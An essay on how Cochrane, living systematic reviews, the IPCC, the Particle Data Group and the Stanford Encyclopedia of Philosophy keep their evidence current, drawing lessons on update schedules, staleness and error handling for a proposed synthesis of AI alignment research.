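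Delays have since shortened. Cochrane's *Welcome to the Author Digest, January 2026* (2026) reports a median wait of 16.4 weeks for a first decision in 2025. The median time from submission to publication fell from 11.9 months in January 2026 to 8.6 in July, and Sarkar's next target is six months. She attributes the slowness partly to duplicated effort and unnecessary rounds of revision, which a central office can cut more easily than 52 separate ones.

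But Cochrane's output has recovered less than its speed. It published 42 more items in 2025 than in 2024, of which 27 were protocols and 15 were finished reviews or updates. The additional protocols should lead to more reviews later, if the authors complete them.

The number of updates is more worrying for a cumulative synthesis. Cochrane published 105 updates in 2025, and the Library held 9,240 reviews, including withdrawn ones, when *Analysis of Cochrane systematic reviews* was written. At that rate, updating every review once would take nearly 90 years. Many do not need updating because they have been withdrawn or answer questions that nobody is still studying, but there must be a good number whose conclusions new trials could change.

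In *Six Months Later*, Hilda Bastian, a longtime contributor turned critic, writes about Cochrane's handling of a disputed review on chronic fatigue syndrome. She presumes that reviews are going out of date faster since the editorial groups lost their funding, and says that Cochrane has weakened its means of dealing with outdated or inaccurate ones. She also objects that its website still promises the best evidence, as if nothing had changed. She gives no count of outdated reviews, but the update figures also suggest that reviews are going out of date faster.

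A central office makes editing more consistent, and a single funder can no longer remove 20 editorial teams at once. But any delay in that office now holds up everything. The change might have been easier if Cochrane had hired the editors before the groups closed. A synthesis of alignment research would be much smaller and could manage with one office from the start, but would need spare editors for the months when submissions pile up.

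### Why new reviews are not free everywhere

Under a 2013 policy, anyone can read a Cochrane review for free 12 months after publication. Before then, people in many countries need a subscription, usually through a library or hospital. Protocols are free as soon as they are published.

Cochrane had hoped to make all its reviews free on publication by 2025, and its board renewed that commitment in 2022. In January 2024, Cochrane adopted a slower plan because, it says, no sustainable way to pay for the original goal was available in time. Giving up the royalties would have removed two-thirds of the charity's income. Cochrane still wants full open access but no longer gives a date.

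Many journals solve this problem by charging authors instead of readers. Cochrane considers that unfair, and it would be odd to charge its authors when they already work unpaid. Cochrane also refuses money from drug and device companies, which many medical charities depend on.

Cochrane prefers to sell licences that cover a whole country. In 14 countries, a government agency pays for everyone, so a patient can open a new review without logging in. Cochrane also gives free access to more than 100 low- and middle-income countries, and the two arrangements together cover over three billion people. National licences keep the royalties coming without shutting out individual readers, but only where a government is willing to pay.

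Cochrane and Wiley hope to go further by opening the Library to an entire region once enough of its countries have bought licences. This could bring back the free-rider problem among governments, because a health ministry that expects neighbouring countries to buy enough licences has less reason to buy its own.

The board has set aside £3 million in a continuity fund in case the move to open access cuts the charity's income. That is about five months of royalties. It would give the charity time to shrink or find other money, but could not replace subscriptions for long.

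A shortage of reviews threatens the same income. Cochrane warns in its 2024 accounts that Wiley could end its contract early if Cochrane fails to keep up a steady supply. So the loss of NIHR's money could still hurt the charity indirectly, even though none of that money passed through its accounts. This has not happened so far. Licence sales grew by 1% in 2024 even though the number of reviews fell by almost a third. Subscribers may be paying mainly for the thousands of reviews already in the Library, or they may be slow to cancel.

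### AI and a shared infrastructure

At Cochrane's annual meeting in November 2025, the treasurer listed "Impact of AI" first among four financial challenges. The slides, in Cochrane's *Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025), give no explanation. One likely worry is that doctors will ask a chatbot what a review found, giving libraries less reason to renew their subscriptions. Another is that AI tools could help competing teams produce reviews much faster, and the 2024 accounts already list slow production as a threat to Cochrane's relevance. Cochrane also has to pay for new technology, including an AI-assisted pilot that it planned for 2026.

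Sarkar is more optimistic about demand. She argues that the spread of unreliable machine-written text makes trustworthy evidence more necessary. She may well be right, but the editors of *Index Medicus* found that people can need something and still be unwilling to pay for it.

Funders have meanwhile become more interested in systems that many organisations can share. The Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative grew out of discussions at the Prague conference in September 2024. The Wellcome Trust, a large British foundation that funds health research, supports it, although Cochrane's reports do not give the amount. The collaborative aims to build a global system for creating, sharing and reusing structured data from evidence syntheses. A team could then reuse trial results that another team had already extracted, instead of extracting them again from the paper.

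Cochrane helped lead the collaborative from early on. In November 2025 it told members that its principles closely matched the collaborative's and that the partnership could put Cochrane at the forefront of its field. The board sounded more cautious in April 2026, when it discussed how far to take part in the next steps. It saw both risks and opportunities, and agreed that any partnership must protect Cochrane's uniqueness and independence. It also wanted the network to be closely involved in the decision.

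The board did not spell out the risks, but sharing the data behind Cochrane's reviews could reduce its subscription income. Other organisations could freely use the data to build rival reviews, and some customers might stop paying for Cochrane's. If Cochrane does not join a shared system, it may miss money from funders who now prefer such systems, and competitors could build one without it. A new synthesis of alignment research would have no subscription income to lose, so it could publish its extracted data from the start.

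## How long do living systematic reviews last, and how often should a synthesis be updated?

Cochrane's slow updating matters more the faster new studies make a review's conclusions out of date. Researchers have measured how fast this happens for medical reviews, but nobody seems to have done so for alignment.

### How quickly ordinary reviews go out of date

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 medical reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Each review combined trials of a specific drug, device or procedure, and the typical one covered 13 trials and about 2,700 patients. The team looked for later evidence and checked it for signals that the review needed updating.

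Some signals were numerical, such as a result gaining or losing statistical significance, or the estimated effect changing by at least half. These counted only if they concerned deaths or one of the review's main outcomes. Others needed judgement, such as evidence of a new harm, a substantially different account of how well a treatment worked, or a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions.

The team found a signal that an update was needed for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years. But 23 reviews had one within two years, 15 within one year, and seven were already out of date when they were published. Slow publication was probably a large part of the problem. Well over a year typically passed between a review's last search and its appearance in an index, and only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year of the search.

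Reviews of heart and circulation treatments reached a signal that they needed updating at 2.7 times the rate of other reviews. Reviews whose studies had disagreed did so at about twice the rate. This is a bad sign for alignment, where researchers use many different models and measures. However, nothing about a review at publication reliably predicted whether it would need updating within two years. A team can't pick out the short-lived reviews in advance, so it has to keep looking for new studies.

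### The first living reviews

Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review in 2014. They were responding to evidence that a study's results typically took 2.5 to 6.5 years to reach a published review, according to Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues (2026) in *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*. A team that searched continually could add each study soon after it appeared. If a search found nothing new, the team would only need to change the search date, as Mavergames and Elliott explain in *Living systematic reviews*.

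Cochrane and other groups piloted living systematic reviews before the pandemic. Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, interviewed 27 people involved in six pilots and collected monthly records of the work. Two to four authors maintained each review. Teams spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on a review and screened between three and 300 records. Much of this variation came from the topics. The team studying delayed antibiotics for respiratory infections found no new trials during the pilot, while the team studying the Zika virus found 96 new studies to add to the 101 it had started with.

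Most participants were enthusiastic, although the interviewers had worked on Cochrane's pilot programme, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The participants' main worry was whether they could keep the reviews going. Five of the six reviews had some money for staff, and several people doubted that the work could continue without it. One author called the work "a job that never ends", and a search specialist asked what would happen if a key team member took leave.

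Small, frequent updates probably don't save search time compared with large, occasional ones, though some authors hoped they would take less time overall. One specialist said that an ordinary update needed one to five days of searching every two years, whereas a living review needed a morning every month, which comes to about 12 working days over two years. In its guidance for living reviews, Cochrane (2019) noted that no research had compared the total costs of the two approaches, and advised teams to plan cautiously.

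### How long teams kept going

Akl, El Khoury and colleagues (2023), in *The life and death of living systematic reviews*, found 76 living reviews with 279 published versions between them. The median was two versions per review, and the most prolific team had published 19. This median is a poor guide to how long living reviews last, because the search ended in April 2021 and 63% of the reviews concerned covid-19, so many of them were only months old.

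In the survey, teams that were still publishing updates mostly kept to their plans, with a median interval only 12% longer than promised. But of the 19 reviews with a planned interval and at least one update, eight had gone more than three times that interval since their latest version, which would be over a year for a review due every four months. This looks more like stopping suddenly than slowing down, and it resembles what happened to the Alignment Newsletter. None of the 76 teams had included a retirement notice in its latest version.

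A follow-up to the survey brought the total to 168 living reviews. Natarajan and colleagues report that approaches to the timing of updates again varied widely, and that the number of living reviews was still growing quickly.

A well-supported team can do much better. The Pan American Health Organization, the World Health Organization's office for the Americas, began a living review of covid-19 treatments in April 2020 with 44 studies. After 48 updates it covered 924 randomised trials. The organization needed the review to advise governments, which probably gave it more reason to keep paying for it than most universities have.

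### What happened to Cochrane's covid-19 reviews

Cochrane published 25 living reviews on covid-19. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) reports that, as of June 2023, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four had been updated more than once. Six teams had promised updates at fixed intervals of four to six months, but only one kept to its schedule.

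De Silva and her colleagues could also count the trials missing from 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still officially living. They compared the reviews with a list of trials that another team maintained for Australia's living covid-19 guidelines. Of the 241 relevant trials on the list, the review teams had dealt with 118 and listed four more as awaiting assessment, which left 119 missing. The team that maintained the list had therefore already found and sorted nearly all the evidence that the review teams needed, for a different purpose.

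Most of the missing trials came out after the latest version of the review. But 49 came out while a finished manuscript was waiting for publication, so the authors' pace was only part of the problem. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months. It published none of the 13 versions submitted later that quickly, and ten took more than six months.

A missing trial may not change a review's conclusion. Most of the six authors interviewed thought their conclusions still held even though their searches were out of date, and some said the treatment no longer mattered to doctors. They had no good way to tell readers this. One said, "We do not need further updates, but there is no way to show that". Only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode let readers see studies found after publication.

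The interviewees blamed editorial delays, the burden of screening, lost funding and fading commitment. When the emergency eased, clinicians went back to their normal work. When the special grants ended, several teams turned to their own institutions for money and treated the living review as one more research task. Some retired their reviews. The work also depended on fairly few people, since one person was the contact author for five of the 25 reviews and two others were contact authors for three each.

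Living guidelines have the same problem. Natarajan and colleagues point out that a guideline can last only as long as the reviews it relies on. The guideline panel changes its advice to doctors when new evidence arrives, so it needs somebody to keep those reviews current.

### When to start, update and stop

Under Cochrane's 2019 guidance, a team should start a living review only if the question is a priority for decisions, the evidence is uncertain, and new studies are likely to change the conclusion. The team also needs a project manager, a search expert and at least two people to screen records every month. Its members should say in advance whether they would hand over leadership if they could no longer continue.

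Few teams follow these rules closely. A later comparison of 23 Cochrane living reviews with a random 23 from elsewhere found that ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three conditions for starting, and none of the others did. *What does it mean to be 'living'*, from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), reports that 83% of the Cochrane reviews and 9% of the others met at least three items of Cochrane's guidance. The comparison relied on what the review teams had written down, so some may have had good reasons that they did not state. CEBM asks whether researchers are unaware of the standards or can't meet them. Either explanation is plausible, and the pilots suggest that monthly searching alone would be too much for many unpaid teams.

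Cochrane's guidance gives teams two ways to time their updates. They can publish on a fixed schedule, which suits a topic with many new studies, or whenever new evidence is likely to change the conclusions. In both cases they search the main databases every month. A team that waits for important evidence can have three kinds of month:

- If it finds nothing, it posts the new search date.
- If it finds studies that are unlikely to matter, it says how many are waiting and adds them later, once an editor has agreed.
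- If it finds studies that probably do matter, it warns readers that an update is coming and starts work on it.

Deciding which new evidence matters enough to justify an update is the difficult part. Cochrane said in 2019 that nobody had established numerical thresholds for this, so a team has to choose its own and publish them in the protocol. The signals that Shojania and colleagues used would be a reasonable starting point for alignment. A curator could reopen a conclusion when a method's estimated effect changes by half, or when someone reports that a training method causes a new kind of misbehaviour.

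A team can stop updating a living review if the question no longer matters, the answer has become reasonably certain, or researchers have stopped producing relevant studies. These are also reasons not to start one. Cochrane recommends checking for these conditions once a year. A team that stops should publish a final update and say in the abstract when the review was living and why that ended. When Cochrane issued this advice, none of its own living reviews had yet gone through the process of stopping.

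Some journals set a time limit on living reviews. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* reports that the BMJ gives them two years, after which editors and authors decide whether to continue. This seems sensible because it forces a decision even if everyone has lost interest.

Teams can also plan for the end of a grant. *Respiratory and Cardiovascular Health Effects of e-Cigarette Substitution*, a protocol for two living reviews, describes what the team would do when its funding ran out in September 2023. They would first look for more money. If they found none, they would ask whether at least two members could volunteer for a year of updates and a final revision. If not, they would publish an ordinary review and stop. Few alignment projects seem to have had a plan like this, though it takes only one paragraph to write.

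In November 2026, Cochrane announced its handbook's first chapter on living reviews, 12 years after the original proposal. It covers what counts as a living review, when one is appropriate and which methods to use. Cochrane is also considering whether living review teams could publish their data more often. That might have helped the covid-19 teams, who had no easy way to show readers new trials between full versions.

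### How much is out of date at any given time?

A simple model can help in choosing how often to update a synthesis. Suppose its claims go stale at a constant yearly rate, *r*, whatever their age. After *t* years without a check, the share still current is e^(−*rt*). The half-life, the time for half of the claims to go stale, is 0.693/*r* years.

Now suppose that curators check and correct every claim once every *T* years. No claims are stale just after a revision, and the stale share then grows until the next one. Averaging e^(−*rt*) over the whole interval gives (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*), the share that is current when a reader arrives at a random moment. The rest is stale:

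average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*)

When the interval is short compared with the half-life, this is close to *rT*/2, so updating twice as often roughly halves the stale share.

The 5.5-year half-life from medicine gives an *r* of 0.126. If curators update every two years, *rT* is 0.252 and the average stale share is about 12%. The table gives results for other half-lives and intervals.

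| Half-life | Every two years | Yearly | Every three months | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 12% | 6% | 2% | Under 1% |
| 3 years | 20% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| 1 year | 46% | 28% | 8% | 3% |
| 6 months | 66% | 46% | 15% | 6% |

If alignment claims had a half-life of one year, moving from yearly to quarterly updates would cut the stale share from 28% to 8%, but curators would have to do four times as many revisions. Monthly updates would triple that work and cut the stale share by only another five percentage points, which is probably a poor use of curators' time.

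The model fits the medical data fairly well. A constant rate with a half-life of 5.5 years implies that 22% of reviews have a signal within two years, and Shojania and colleagues found 23%. But they counted a whole review as out of date when any one of its important results changed. A single claim would usually last longer than a whole review, so 12% may be too high for individual medical claims.

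Delays before publication make a large difference to the stale share. The formula assumes that readers see a revision as soon as the curators finish searching. If publication takes another *L* years, the current share is multiplied by e^(−*rL*). In the covid-19 reviews that De Silva and colleagues studied, the median time from search to publication was about five months. With a one-year half-life, that delay would raise the stale share under quarterly updates from 8% to 31%, slightly worse than yearly updates with no delay. Cutting the delay to a month would bring the share down to 13%, so a team would do better to do that before trying to search more often.

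Frequent updates also raise the risk of false positives. If a training method has no effect, and a team tests all the results so far after each of ten equal batches, using the usual 5% threshold, the team has about a 19% chance of announcing an effect at some point. Natarajan and colleagues describe several corrections for this, but note that a team may not need one if it only reports the best current estimate, without a rule that triggers a decision. Curators of an alignment synthesis could avoid most of the problem by publishing the estimate and its uncertainty with each update, and not announcing an effect just because one update crossed the threshold.

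### Measuring the half-life of alignment claims

The one-year half-life is an assumption. It is plausible because models change so quickly, but the true figure could easily be six months or three years, and it probably differs between topics. The speed at which companies withdraw models isn't enough to determine it, because a claim can still hold after the model it was based on is withdrawn.

A small team could measure the half-life much as Shojania's did. It could take 100 claims from alignment surveys published in 2023 and 2024 and write down in advance what would count as a signal for updating. Two people, at least one of whom knows the topic, would then search for later evidence on each claim and judge the claim independently. Shojania and colleagues listed their lack of topic experts as a limitation. The judges could use the scale in *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating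 systematic reviews*, which runs from "still valid" through "possibly" and "probably" out of date to "out of date".

To find the rate, the team would divide the number of signals by the total follow-up time across all claims, counting each claim's time only until its first signal. For instance, 50 signals in 72 claim-years would give a rate of 0.69 a year, or a half-life of one year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.3 years. That is precise enough to choose between quarterly and yearly updates.

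However, if nobody retests a claim, nobody will find a signal that it needs updating, and it will seem to last forever. Important medical treatments often get further trials, but independent replications are uncommon in alignment research. A team that only read later papers would therefore overestimate the half-life of claims. It could correct for this by choosing perhaps 20 of the claims that haven't been retested at random and paying someone to rerun the experiments on current models.

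### A schedule for alignment evidence

Until someone has done that work, maintainers could start with the schedule below and adjust it as evidence comes in. The intervals are judgements based on the model and the record from medicine.

| Task | When | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Continuous alerts, with screening at least monthly | Date of the last completed search, and studies waiting for assessment |
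| Correction of errors | Within a week of confirming the error | A dated correction |
| Revision of fast-moving topics, such as training against deception | Every three months | A new version, even if the conclusion is the same |
| Revision of slower topics, such as the reliability of an established test | Yearly | The same |
| Revision of conceptual arguments | Every two years | The same |
| Check after a trigger | Within a month | A warning on the affected claims, then the outcome |
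| Retirement | Automatic, once a revision is a full interval late | A notice with the date and the reason |

Searching takes little enough effort to do continuously, especially if software can handle some of the screening. Curators should search in more than one way. When three groups independently looked for trials of long covid treatments, only about a quarter of the trials turned up in all three searches, according to Natarajan and colleagues. Alignment papers are scattered over more kinds of source than medical trials are, so a single search would probably miss even more.

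Errors need a separate, faster process. If a curator has entered a wrong number or an invented title, readers should not have to wait three months for the next revision, because fixing it rarely requires a new analysis. If the error affects a conclusion, the curator can flag the conclusion at once and redo the analysis within the month.

The revision intervals differ because conceptual arguments, such as those on Arbital's pages, go out of date slowly, while a result about which monitoring method catches the most misbehaviour may not hold for the next generation of models. Suppose a synthesis covered 40 questions, with ten revised quarterly, 20 yearly and ten every two years. Its curators would have to make 65 revisions a year, more than one a week. If each took 32 hours, as the busiest month did in Cochrane's pilots, revisions alone would take 2,080 hours a year, which is more than one person's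 working year. A team that could not manage this would do better to cover fewer questions than to revise them late.

Triggers are necessary because claims don't go stale at a constant rate. A new generation of models can put dozens of claims in doubt in one week. Curators would then mark each affected claim as untested on current models and look for retests. They would have to define a new generation beforehand, because companies release minor versions so often that a trigger for every release would amount to another schedule. Other triggers would include a retraction, a failed replication, and a newly discovered flaw in a widely used test. After a failed replication, the claim should carry a warning until someone has judged which study was wrong.

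A change in appraisal methods should also trigger an update. Natarajan and colleagues report that switching a living Cochrane review of psoriasis treatments to a newer tool for judging bias moved 45% of the trials for one main outcome into a different category. A synthesis that used a new tool only for new studies would be judging old and new studies by different standards.

Curators could also plan for the next generation of models before it arrives. In a prospective meta-analysis, reviewers choose the studies and methods before anyone knows the results. Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* that this reduces bias and lets the researchers agree on common measures. They also describe a version in which research teams share data continuously, so the combined result stays current. If several alignment groups expect to test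 the same training method on the next models, they could agree in advance on one measure of deception. Curators could then combine the groups' results, which they often can't do now.

The retirement notice should appear automatically. In every version, the curators should print the date of the next revision and a retirement date, after which readers should treat the page as retired. For a topic revised quarterly, the retirement date would be six months after publication. A curator who revises the page, or checks it and finds nothing to change, moves both dates forward. If nobody does, the website displays a notice on the retirement date, with "no curator renewed this page" as the default reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives its authors deadlines for revising entries, but it relies on editors to enforce them. A printed retirement date would still work if there were no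 editors or money left and the page survived only as a saved copy.

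## How do climate science, particle physics and philosophy renew their reference works?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks its authors to revise their entries every few years. The Particle Data Group updates its tables of particle properties every year, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. All three depend on hundreds of unpaid experts and have lasted more than 30 years. A few governments can hold up all of the IPCC's work, while a late encyclopedia author can hold up only one entry.

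### How the IPCC writes an assessment

Two United Nations agencies, one for weather and one for the environment, founded the IPCC in 1988 to tell governments what climate research shows. Its member governments elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work. Three working groups each write a report: one on physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation (ways to limit climate change).

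Governments and observer organisations nominate IPCC authors, and the IPCC's bureau chooses among them for a mix of expertise and regions. In August 2025 it chose more than 600 for the seventh assessment. The authors are volunteers. Their institutions support them, their governments usually pay for travel, and the IPCC helps scientists from developing countries, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal.

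Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to answer every comment, and the IPCC publishes the comments and the answers. The physical science report in the sixth assessment drew about 78,000 comments. Each chapter's review editors, who did not write it, check that its authors have taken the comments seriously.

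Government delegates then meet the authors, usually for a week or more, and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Delegates accept the chapters themselves as a whole, without editing them.

The central organisation is small, with about a dozen staff in Geneva and a trust fund that relies on voluntary contributions. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States has given about $67 million, or 30% of all contributions so far. That implies a total of about $220 million, or about $6 million a year, which is less than Cochrane's central charity spends. This total excludes the authors' time and the support units that individual countries provide for the working groups.

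### The glacier error

A chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report on impacts said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 article in the magazine New Scientist. The glaciers are too thick to melt that fast. The date may have been a misprint of 2350, the year given in an earlier study.

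Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors did not follow up their comments properly. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, nearly three years after the report came out. The delegates' line-by-line approval did not prevent it, because the claim was in a chapter and not in the summary they examined. A provenance record might have prevented it, since anyone who followed the reference back two steps would have reached a magazine.

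The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the council concluded that the process had worked well overall but had not kept up with the size of the job. Over the next two years the IPCC set up an executive committee to act between plenary meetings, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors, and tightened its rules on unpublished sources. It also made a single term the norm for its chair.

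The council had wanted an executive director too, but the governments did not create the post. It had also suggested that governments send written comments on the summary before the approval meeting, where the summary continued to be approved line by line.

### The dispute over the next assessment

The IPCC has kept volunteer authors from American institutions despite losing American government funding. The American government missed an IPCC plenary for the first time in March 2025, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the panel. The United States contributed no money in 2025 and nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. Carbon Brief nevertheless counted 55 authors at American institutions, whom other organisations had nominated. Philanthropies and a new alliance of American universities have been raising money for travel.

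The other governments are divided over when to publish. One camp wants all three working group reports in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", a five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. The other, in which India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been prominent, wants at least one report to come later. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa calls it the sixth in a row without an agreement. IISD's *IPCC 63 Reveals Entrenched Positions on AR7 Workplan* reports that governments settled the timetable for the previous two assessments with little difficulty, and that many delegates worry governments are micromanaging the bureau.

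*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables still under discussion. The fastest would finish in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029, a ten-month difference that governments have argued over for nearly three years. The case for going slower has some force. The authors would have less than three years from their selection, and even the fastest schedule would deliver two of the three reports after the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. But the stocktake itself finishes at the end of 2028, and the next one is five years later.

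Governments also argued about the budget, because some thought particular spending plans favoured one timetable. Without an approved budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it already had. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks reports that governments agreed a partial budget, which the chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". The talks were online, and a negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries could take part. More than 30 had warned beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections.

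Governments again postponed the decision on the timetable, this time until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that the reports could meet the 2028 deadline only if governments decided by the end of 2026. If he was right, the camp that wanted a slower timetable has largely won by preventing a decision, which is a weakness of any body that sets its schedule by consensus.

### The Particle Data Group

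In 1957 the physicists Arthur Rosenfeld and Murray Gell-Mann published an article with tables of particle masses and lifetimes. Rosenfeld also needed these figures for computer programs used in his experiments at Berkeley, so he and his colleague Walter Barkas updated the tables and sent them round with a wallet-sized summary card. "The damn thing just grew," Rosenfeld said later. The tables became the *Review of Particle Physics*, now the most cited publication in the field. The group that produces it still has its headquarters at what is now Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

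The group still depended on its founder, Rosenfeld, and nearly failed after he left. Trippe (1984), in *Compilation of Data on Elementary Particles*, recalls that Rosenfeld and another senior scientist had both gone by about 1977. The remaining staff knew how to produce the *Review*, but none of them had enough standing at the laboratory to defend its budget. When federal cuts arrived in 1981, senior researchers who saw the compilers as competitors for money cut the group's funding sharply. The 1982 edition came out three months late, and other compilations stopped.

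Physicists elsewhere protested, and three committees backed the group. The laboratory assigned two senior researchers to spend 5 to 10% of their time on a steering committee with Trippe. The US Department of Energy provided about a third of the money the group needed from outside the laboratory's budget, so that the group competed less with colleagues' experiments for funding. The group also budgeted for its physicists to spend half their time on research, partly to maintain their expertise and partly because physicists tended to look down on full-time compilers. Staff scientists still typically divide their time this way.

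The 2026 edition has 251 authors in 27 countries, according to Berkeley Lab's *Particle Data Group* page. Most are volunteers who look after one article or one section of the tables. CERN Courier's *The physicist's guide to the universe* (2017) reported that the coordinating group at Berkeley had the equivalent of only 3.5 full-time physicists. The US Department of Energy provides most of the money. Japanese agencies, Italy's nuclear physics institute and the European laboratory CERN also contribute, and many authors get support from their own institutes.

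Each new result passes through several people, whose jobs the Particle Data Group's *The PDG Manual* (2025) sets out:

1. A literature searcher scans about 30 journals and assigns relevant papers to particles.
2. An encoder reads each paper and drafts an entry.
3. An overseer reads the paper too, and the two discuss the entry until they agree.
4. A verifier from the team that made the measurement checks the draft and can ask for corrections.
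5. The editor checks that the entry is technically correct and runs the averages.

The fourth step is unusual and seems worth the trouble. In 1984, about 70% of the physicists the group wrote to replied, and a third of those who replied made a useful comment even when they found no mistake. The physicists who made a measurement can object to its entry, but the overseer makes the decision.

The Particle Data Group updates its tables online every year, in two rounds between September and April. In even-numbered years it also publishes a journal edition and a printed book. Authors revise the longer review articles mostly in odd-numbered years, which spreads out the editor's work. Between editions the group posts dated corrections on its website. It can also add important results quickly. In 2012 it delayed publication and added the Higgs boson discovery within eight days of the announcement.

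The manual allows the group to dismiss authors who are late or do not answer messages, although it rarely does. The group asks authors who want to leave to give at least three months' notice before the next round. It also normally replaces a review article's authors after a few editions, even if they have done nothing wrong, so that the article keeps up with the field. The head of the group can stay much longer. Michael Barnett led it for 25 years, until Juerg Beringer took over in 2016.

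### What the group does when measurements disagree

The tables separate the measurements that go into an average from those that do not, and often explain why. The group may exclude a result because a later one supersedes it, it has no stated error, it rests on doubtful assumptions, or it clashes with more reliable results. Particle Data Group's *Introduction* (2024) says that judging which results are more reliable is sometimes quite subjective. The excluded results usually stay on the page, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the average. One dispute over data missing from the summary tables led to a threatened lawsuit.

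Often nobody can tell which of two good measurements is wrong. The group then keeps both and widens the error on the average. It first gives each measurement *x*ᵢ, with error *δ*ᵢ, a weight *w*ᵢ = 1/*δ*ᵢ², so that precise results count for more. From these it calculates:

average = Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, with an error of 1/√(Σ*w*ᵢ)

χ² = Σ*w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average)²

With *N* measurements whose stated errors are realistic, χ² should be about *N* − 1. If it is larger, the results are further apart than their errors allow, and the group multiplies the error on the average by a scale factor:

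*S* = √(χ²/(*N* − 1))

If *S* is 1 or less, the error is unchanged. If χ² is very large, the group may decline to give an average.

The mass of the charged kaon, a short-lived particle, is a well-known case. The two most precise measurements, in millions of electronvolts (MeV), are 493.696 ± 0.007 from 1991 and 493.636 ± 0.011 from 1988. They differ by 0.060, several times either error. Their weighted average, 493.679 ± 0.006, looks very precise. But according to *Charged Kaon Mass* (Trippe, 2025), χ² is 21.2 when it should be about 1, a disagreement that chance would produce about four times in a million. So *S* is √21.2, or 4.6, and the error grows from 0.006 to 0.027.

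The published average, which also includes four older and less precise measurements, is 493.677 ± 0.013, with a scale factor of 2.4. The older results hardly move the average, but they halve its error by increasing *N*, even though they do little to explain why the two best measurements disagree. The group tries to limit this effect by leaving very imprecise results out of the calculation of *S*, but only one of the four was imprecise enough to be left out. The formula also widens the error without identifying which team made the mistake.

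It is still more honest than printing 0.006 or choosing one of the two results. Trippe last revised the explanation in 1994, and the Particle Data Group's *K± Mass* page still shows the same two conflicting results, so anyone who looks up the kaon's mass learns that physicists have not settled it.

Curators of alignment research could use the same arithmetic when two teams have run the same test on the same model. Suppose one team finds that a training method cuts deception by 30 ± 3 percentage points, and another finds 12 ± 4. The plain weighted average is 24 ± 2. With the scale factor of 3.6, the curators would print 24 ± 9, and readers would see that the experiment needs repeating. The calculation doesn't help when the teams used different measures of deception, as they often do.

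### The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy

Edward Zalta started the encyclopedia in 1995 at a Stanford research centre, after its director, the philosopher John Perry, suggested an online reference work. Zalta's idea was to publish signed, refereed articles, as a printed encyclopedia does, but on a website where their authors could keep changing them. The encyclopedia now has well over a thousand entries, all free to read.

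Volunteer subject editors, each responsible for an area such as ethics or logic, decide which entries the encyclopedia needs and invite specialists to write them. They also referee drafts and substantial revisions. Each author agrees to maintain the entry as well as write it, and gets a deadline for the next revision, usually about four years ahead. If the author can't or won't revise, the editors can find a co-author or commission a new entry from someone else.

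The encyclopedia saves a fixed copy of its full contents four times a year and gives each copy a permanent address, so that scholars can cite a sentence even if the author later deletes it. The archive also makes it easier to replace an author, because the original entry stays online under its author's name after a successor's entry replaces it.

American public grants paid for much of the encyclopedia's early development. Zalta and his colleagues wanted to keep it free without applying for grants indefinitely, so in the early 2000s they asked university libraries to help build an endowment, a fund that pays out its investment income and preserves its capital. Libraries gave more than $2 million, Stanford raised more, and the National Endowment for the Humanities provided a matching grant.

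This was a free-rider problem, which the organisers handled sensibly by asking for a limited contribution instead of a permanent subscription and promising to return the money if the encyclopedia closed. Libraries were also used to paying for reference works, and a free one could save them money later. Alignment research has no equivalent group of customers.

At a withdrawal rate of 4%, the $2 million endowment yields $80,000 a year, roughly one salary. The encyclopedia also receives support from Stanford and small fees from individual members for formatted copies of entries. The endowment income is still valuable because nobody has to renew it, and a modest amount can support a small team when the authors and subject editors work unpaid.

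Zalta has also made the encyclopedia less dependent on himself. Uri Nodelman had worked on it, including its software, for about two decades when he became joint editor with Zalta in 2022. Colin Allen, another early collaborator, helped design the editorial system. A long overlap gives a successor time to learn what the founder never wrote down, as did the months that Boas and Feller spent at one desk at Mathematical Reviews. It is unclear how Stanford would choose an editor from outside this group.

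### What suits a field that changes within months?

| | How it replaces people | What authors get | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | New authors and a newly elected bureau for each assessment | Prestige; usually travel costs | Two rounds of review; consensus among governments |
| Particle Data Group | Rotates review authors; can dismiss late ones | A named place on the field's most cited publication | Wait for journals; yearly cut-off; small central staff |
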